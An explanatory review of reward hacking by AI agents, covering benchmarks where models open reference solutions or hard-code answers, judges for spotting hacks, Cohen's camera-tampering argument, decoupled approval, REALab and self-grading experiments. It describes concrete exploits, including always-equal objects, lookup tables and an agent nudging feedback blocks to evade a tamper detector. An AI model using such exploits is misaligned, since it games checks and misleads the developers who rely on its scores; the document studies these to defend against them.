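In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the basic version, grading scripts and other revealing files were close to the agent's work, as they are in many public benchmarks. The models used an exploit in 6.5% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

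Thaman then tried four protections:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Revealing files removed | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict formats and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The rate of successful work barely changed, from 83.2% before the protections to 82.8% after. This is encouraging for builders, since the protections are simple and did no visible harm to honest work. But the exploit figures count signs of an exploit in the logs, whether or not it earned a pass. Part of the fall in exploits also came from removing opportunities, such as revealing files that agents could read, so it doesn't show how the same agents would treat a new opportunity.

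*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* measures what agents do when they can access the answers. It adds a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 terminal tasks and records every access to those files. When the instructions contained no warning, Opus 5 opened the files in 30.7% of runs, Sol in 34.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rates for Opus and Sol to about 16–17%, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%.

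Not all of these runs are clear cases of cheating. In one, Opus reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them, though its submission would still have received credit for partly copied work. The figures are also lower bounds on hacking, because the benchmark records only the use of the planted files.

How often models hack spontaneously depends heavily on the kind of task. The same study tested four recent models on two other benchmarks. They hacked at most 2% of the time on EVILGENIE, but on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a special case in the code can pass them. A builder therefore can't look up a single cheating rate for a model and apply it to a new grader.

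An attack success rate is more useful for deciding whether to repair a grader, because it does not depend on the agent's current good behaviour. A spontaneous rate helps more in judging how far to trust scores a particular agent has already received on similar tasks.

### Deciding which passes are hacks

Measuring either rate requires telling hacks from honest solutions, since the grader has passed both. Zeng and colleagues left this decision to Sol, so it also judged its own attacks. If Sol mistook some hacks for honest solutions, the reported attack rates are too low. The hand check in their audit covered only passes that a judge had called hacks, so it could not find hacks that had been judged honest.

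Gabor and colleagues compared model judges with hidden tests on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. A GPT-5 judge saw only the problem and the final program. On problems with sound tests, it caught every hack that human reviewers had confirmed and wrongly flagged one honest submission. But there were only 12 confirmed hacks, and the researchers did not review every submission that all their methods had cleared, so both the judge and the reviewers may have missed some.

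The hidden tests added little to this. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks and three were shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts passed every test. On sound problems, the hidden tests caught every hard-coded answer that had passed the visible tests, so they are still an easy first filter, but they cannot establish alone whether an agent cheated. The judge's good results may not carry over from short contest programs to large projects.

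A second, stricter grader provides evidence that does not depend on a model's judgment. Hu and colleagues trained four small open models on hard programming problems, using a leaky, shared-process grader for the training reward and the stricter grader described earlier to check the same submissions. In the runs where the instructions described the three known ways to fool the leaky grader, the leaky grader's pass rate climbed during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Judged by the leaky score alone, the models would have seemed to be learning to program.

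The difference between two graders is also an imperfect measure. A strict grader may reject an honest answer because of its format. Requiring a known mechanism in the code guards against counting such answers as hacks. Hu and colleagues checked 400 of their confirmed hacks by hand, and all were real. But the comparison missed the hard-coded answers mentioned earlier because they passed both graders.

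In the same study, a model that reviewed submissions before delivery usually accepted more hacks when it was told they had passed the leaky grader. The judge in Zeng and colleagues' loop is also given the score, along with the attacker's summary and a record of the grading. A builder can reduce this risk by having the judge examine the submission before giving it the score.

### What zero successes can establish

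Opus could hack 295 of the original tasks without hints. After Zeng and colleagues repaired them, it failed all three attempts on 201. But three attempts can miss an attack that works only some of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works one time in five will be missed 51% of the time, and one that works half the time will be missed in one test out of eight.

A builder needs 59 independent failed attacks in a row on the same task to rule out an attack success rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. The averages over a hundred tasks are much more precise, but they cannot show that any particular grader is safe.

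More attempts also improve the measurement only for the kind of attacker that makes them. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues ran 49 attacks by agents that could not read the source. None found a way to raise the reported speed-up by slowing down the reference program instead of speeding up the submission. Attackers with the source found this exploit twice. The exploit did not require the source, so an agent without access to it could have found the exploit too.

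Task difficulty also matters. In Thaman's experiment, the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks could still have had true exploit rates of up to 1.3%. On harder versions of the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is large enough to be conclusive on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

A builder who finds no successful attacks should also report which attacker was used, what information it had, how many attempts it made and how difficult the tasks were. The builder should repeat the attacks when a stronger model appears or the grader changes, because the earlier result doesn't apply in either case.

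## Using an isolated grader's score as a training reward

A weakness that attackers rarely find matters more when developers use the grader's score to train an agent than when they use it only to rank agents. On a benchmark, an exploit that turns up once in a thousand attempts hardly changes the average score. In training, an agent may make tens of thousands of attempts, and each time the exploit passes, training makes it more likely in later ones. Developers do not usually train language models with current-reward-function optimization, which would seem to solve the problem because an agent of that design has no reason to tamper.

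### Scoring plans and reinforcing passes

A current-reward-function agent scores its plans before it acts. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how a developer could train one. The developer fits one model of how the world responds to actions and another of the reward, then trains the agent only inside these models, where its actions can't tamper with the learned reward. A coding version would need a model that reliably predicts what submitted code will do, and developers run tests because they lack such a model.

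Developers usually train language models with a policy gradient instead, which adjusts the model's weights after each attempt so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. In a simple form called REINFORCE, the update to the weights θ is

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y).

Here y is the attempt, π(y) is the probability the model gave it, r is its score, b is the recent average score and α sets the size of the step. Moving the weights in the direction of the last factor, ∇ log π(y), makes y more likely. The formula has no term for how the attempt got its score.

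Suppose the instruction for the median task gives three examples that are the same as the three hidden cases. The model submits a working function 20% of the time, a lookup table of the examples 5% of the time and a broken function 75% of the time, so the average score is 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model has one adjustable number for each kind of submission, each kind's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number, and α is 1.

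The next attempt is a lookup table. It passes, so r − b is 0.75. The update raises the lookup table's number by 0.75 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.71. It lowers each of the other numbers by 0.75 times that submission's probability, so the working function's number falls by 0.15 and the broken one's by 0.56. The new probabilities are 14.5% for the lookup table, 24.5% for the working function and 61% for the broken one. This single update has almost tripled the rate of hard-coding, even though the grader was frozen, was isolated and had correct information.

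Averaged over many attempts, the update favours whichever passing submission the model already produces more often. Here the working function's number rises by an average of 0.15 per attempt and the lookup table's by 0.04, so training favours the working function. On a task that the model solves 2% of the time and hard-codes 5% of the time, training favours hard-coding. Training is therefore most likely to settle on a false pass in the hardest tasks, where the barrier already has to be most reliable.

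Likewise, if the model happens to rewrite the comparison and gets a pass, a policy gradient reinforces the tampering, whether or not the model understood what it was doing. Isolation helps because a failed attempt to tamper scores 0, and training then makes further attempts less likely.

The formal claims about current-reward-function agents depend on knowing what quantity the agent maximises. Uesato and colleagues object that one often cannot tell this from the learning algorithm. In their example, leaving out one correction term makes an algorithm learn to tamper, even though the feedback is the same. For a trained agent, one has to study what each update reinforces.

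### What a trained model may come to pursue

A model that passes its tests may have learned to write working code or to get passes, and its behaviour doesn't show which as long as both goals lead to the same actions. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards faces the same ambiguity. The agent may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent, and no observation can refute this.

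Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number from the camera and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can suppose that its reward equals either the number on the box or the number the camera records, and both hypotheses fit all its past experience equally well.

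The argument then needs several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
- It does not consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- It is able to secure lasting control over what the camera sees.

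An agent that meets these conditions could hold a sheet of paper with another number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would rule out the box hypothesis. The agent's best plan would then be to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

For the median task, the corresponding hypotheses are that the reward is 1 when `median` works and that it is 1 when the grader records a 1. Isolation weakens the fourth assumption, because the agent cannot easily write its own score. But a failed attempt shows only that this way of changing the record does not work, so it doesn't refute the second hypothesis. The agent can still run a different test by submitting a lookup table. If the table passes, the agent has evidence that its reward does not depend on whether `median` works on every list.

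Cohen accepts that some agents would not satisfy the third assumption. For a chess program, the hypothesis that it gets a reward for winning is much simpler than the hypothesis that it lives on a planet where a computer evaluates simulated games. For an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Coding agents are closer to the second case, since their work requires them to understand files, processes and tests.

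One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could add an exception to the camera hypothesis for when someone signals that a reward is invalid. More exceptions would make that hypothesis more complicated and perhaps less plausible, which Cohen thinks is worth investigating. Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the second assumption, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

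A more basic objection is that a trained model doesn't have to pursue reward at all. It can understand how the grader works and still have learned only habits that happened to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept this point, which they credit to Turner. They therefore measure reward-seeking more narrowly, as the extent to which a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards change what it does.

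To measure reward-seeking, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The more their choices follow the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

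The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations with conflicts over harmless matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, the checkpoints also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Their response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

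This is evidence that training on scores can make a model care about satisfying the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations and the checkpoints were not the version of o3 that people used. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately include models that please graders as a means to something else. A better grader may not remove the tendency either. A model that correctly predicts an accurate grader gets full marks, so training cannot distinguish it from a model that aims to make the code work. The two may behave differently on work that nobody grades.

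### Why the score cannot show its own errors

Whatever goal the model pursues, a learning algorithm that receives only scores has trouble detecting wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalised this problem with the corrupt-reward Markov decision process. Each state has a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The two rewards may be equal in most states, but in a corrupt state the agent might observe a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0.

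They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the environment. They prove an impossibility theorem that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. This is because any score, high or low, could then mean anything, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one action to another.

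Everitt and colleagues show that an ordinary agent can miss almost all the true reward it could have earned, even when only a few states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Its average regret per step can be 1 − 1/N for N states, which is 0.99 out of a possible 1 when there are 100 states. An agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence can do just as badly, because it may settle on a corrupt state that looks better than all the others.

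Both agents fail because they learn about a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated score there. Decoupled feedback remedies this by letting the agent observe a state's reward from other states. If at most q states give false information, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, in which case most of the observations are correct.

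For code, this suggests grading the same submission in several places. If at most one of three graders is faulty, the majority verdict would be correct. But the theorem requires that most observers report correctly on everything they observe, and a hack inside the submission can break this condition because it reaches every grader. An always-equal object passes any grader that runs in the same process as the submission, so a hundred such graders would all return the same wrong verdict. The graders therefore have to fail in different ways. They could be, for instance, an outside judge, a second test suite by another author, and a person who reads a random sample. The person's review then serves as the safe state.

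Where cross-checking is impossible, an agent can limit the damage through quantilisation, which means choosing at random among all options with a high observed reward instead of taking the highest. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, quantilisation keeps the average regret to about 0.06. On a small grid with one corrupt tile, a standard agent observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01, while quantilising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. Picking randomly among passing submissions would give similar protection on a task where most passes are legitimate, but little where most are hacks.

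### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues build decoupling into the training procedure. In each state, their agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, k, as a suggestion. The supervisor's approval δ(k) measures how good k would be, including its long-term consequences. The agent may receive a corrupted rating, δ(k) + c, where the error c depends on the state that a brought about. The training procedure then updates the policy using the received rating as the rating for k.

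In expectation, the update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)].

The second term splits into a product because the agent samples a and k independently. Its last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes in them cancel. Corruption therefore contributes nothing to the average update.

Suppose that honest work has an approval of 1, and that pressing a certain button has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. The agent picks between them with equal probability. If it learned from ratings of its own actions, pressing the button would be rated 10 and working would be rated 1. With decoupling, the rating for work is 11 if the agent has just pressed the button and 1 if it has not, averaging 6. The rating for pressing the button is 10 or 0, averaging 5. The button raises both averages equally, so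 work stays ahead by 1 however much the button adds.

The proof requires the error to be the same whatever the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They name "self-aggrandizing actions" as the exception, because these raise the feedback only when the agent asks about those same actions. This exception is the main problem for a code grader. If every attempt gets a fresh environment, one submission cannot change another's score, so isolation already prevents the kind of corruption that decoupling removes. But a submission can still raise its own score while the grader runs it.

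Decoupled approval for submissions would require someone to judge the code without running it, which gives up the evidence that tests provide. The method fits an agent's individual commands better. A person or model could rate a proposed command while the agent carries out a different one, so training would not favor a command that corrupted all ratings equally. But the supervisor would have to foresee at every step how the proposed command would affect the final result.

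**REALab.** DeepMind researchers tested the method on *REALab*, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. An agent moves through a simulated 3D room and collects apples. The feedback exists only as the distance between two blocks in the room, which the agent can push or carry. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value given by the blocks ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

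| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, feedback from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent received its true rewards directly, which amounts to perfect isolation. It still moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, and the agent trained with decoupled approval moved them just as often. Even without decoupling, approval removed most of the tampering, because an agent that considers only the rating of its next action has no reason to walk over to the blocks. The approval ratings came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment shows the effect of accurate approval but doesn't show how to obtain it.

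The penalty's failure shows the risk of adding a judge to a training reward. The detector had caught all tampering by an agent it had not seen before. Once its verdict became part of the reward, the agent learned to shift each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Even a judge that stays accurate can leave the agent a reason to hard-code. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the judge catches 90% of hard-coded passes and sets their score to 0. Hard-coding still earns 0.1 on average, which is better than failing. Subtracting more than about 0.11 points for each hard-coded pass the judge catches would make hard-coding worse than failing, but only while the agent's hacks resemble the ones the builder used to measure the 90% catch rate.

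Kumar and colleagues say that careful isolation may sometimes secure the feedback, as when a robot works far from the machines that compute its reward. They expect tampering to be hardest to avoid when the feedback mechanism is made of things the agent must handle to do its task. A grader that executes submitted code is close to the second case.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

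Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, come closest to turning current-reward-function optimization into a training method. Their method wraps an algorithm that stores its experiences and learns from them how much reward to expect. Each new experience consists of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. Before storing it, the method asks what the agent would become by learning from it:

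1. A reward model, trained on earlier experience, predicts the reward. If the observed reward is close to the prediction, the method accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It estimates how much reward each copy would collect, using the agent's present reward model and its present estimate of later rewards. Both stay fixed during the comparison.
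4. It accepts the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

One test used a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy of the agent that learned from the +10 would start to collect rocks. The current reward model still counts each rock as −1, so that copy scores worse and the method rejects the experience. An ordinary learner would store the +10 and update its estimates to match.

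The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the estimate for each copy is within ε of its true return. If the method accepts an experience, the copy that learned from it has an estimate at least as high as the other's, so its true return is at most 2ε lower than the other's. By the same reasoning, the method never rejects an experience that would improve the true return by more than 2ε. The bound covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of accepted experiences.

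Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks (one with a robot arm and two with walking robots), with ten runs each. The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards in all seven environments. The new method's final true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the control tasks, it also did much better than an agent that stopped learning after its initial training, so its results there did not come merely from rejecting everything new.

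These results depend on conditions that a coding task may not meet. The reward model first has to learn from experiences that contain no hacks. In the gridworlds, those experiences came from a version of each environment without the loophole. In the control tasks, random actions were enough because they rarely triggered the fault. The main experiments also used the true rules of the environment to predict what each copy would do. In one gridworld, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The researchers supplied a world model that the bucket did not affect, so the experiment does not show how an agent could detect false observations by itself.

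To use the method on a language model, a developer would need a collection of verified honest attempts and a reward model that can distinguish a working `median` from a lookup table. If the reward model predicts a pass for both, the first step accepts the lookup table without a check. The developer would also have to adapt the method to policy gradients and do two short training runs whenever a score is surprising. Using only the first step would take much less work. A developer could hold back unexpected passes, such as the first pass on a task the model has always failed, until a person or a stricter grader has examined them. This would delay some real breakthroughs, but unexpected passes are also the ones most worth checking.

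### Evidence from trained language models

Removing the agent's control over its score changes what it learns. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the first arrangement, the model graded its own answer and that grade was the reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but the reward came only from an external measure. In the third, the model did not grade itself.

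When Llama's self-grades set its reward on summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external measure of quality stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, quality reached about 0.20. The self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The self-grading instructions were identical in both cases, so the difference of 0.37 comes from using the grades as the reward. The remaining 0.55 is overconfidence that persisted even when the model could not set its own reward.

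The inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades but still did the work, keeping an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Both models are small and the manipulation was very simple, so these figures are little evidence of how often a strong coding agent would find a subtle flaw. They do support not letting a model grade itself during training, even when its self-assessments seem honest at first.

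An external grader is not enough if the submission can fool it, as happened when Hu and colleagues trained models on a leaky grader that ran in the same process as the submission. In training, using a leaky grader differs from letting the model grade itself mainly in how long the model takes to find a way to earn reward without solving the task.

Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to hack its rewards. When the documents reversed the grader's supposed preference, the original model's behaviour shifted towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average, while the version trained to hack shifted by 86. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated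 requests.

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training instructions explicitly permit the hack, so a model that uses it is not disobeying them. Højmark and colleagues note that this reduces the spread of misbehaviour but can still leave undesirable habits. It also leaves the score at 1 for unusable work. Repairing the grader before training avoids both problems by preventing the false pass, so the repair is worth more here than for a benchmark. If a developer discovers the flaw only after training, correcting the scores will not undo what the model has learned from them.
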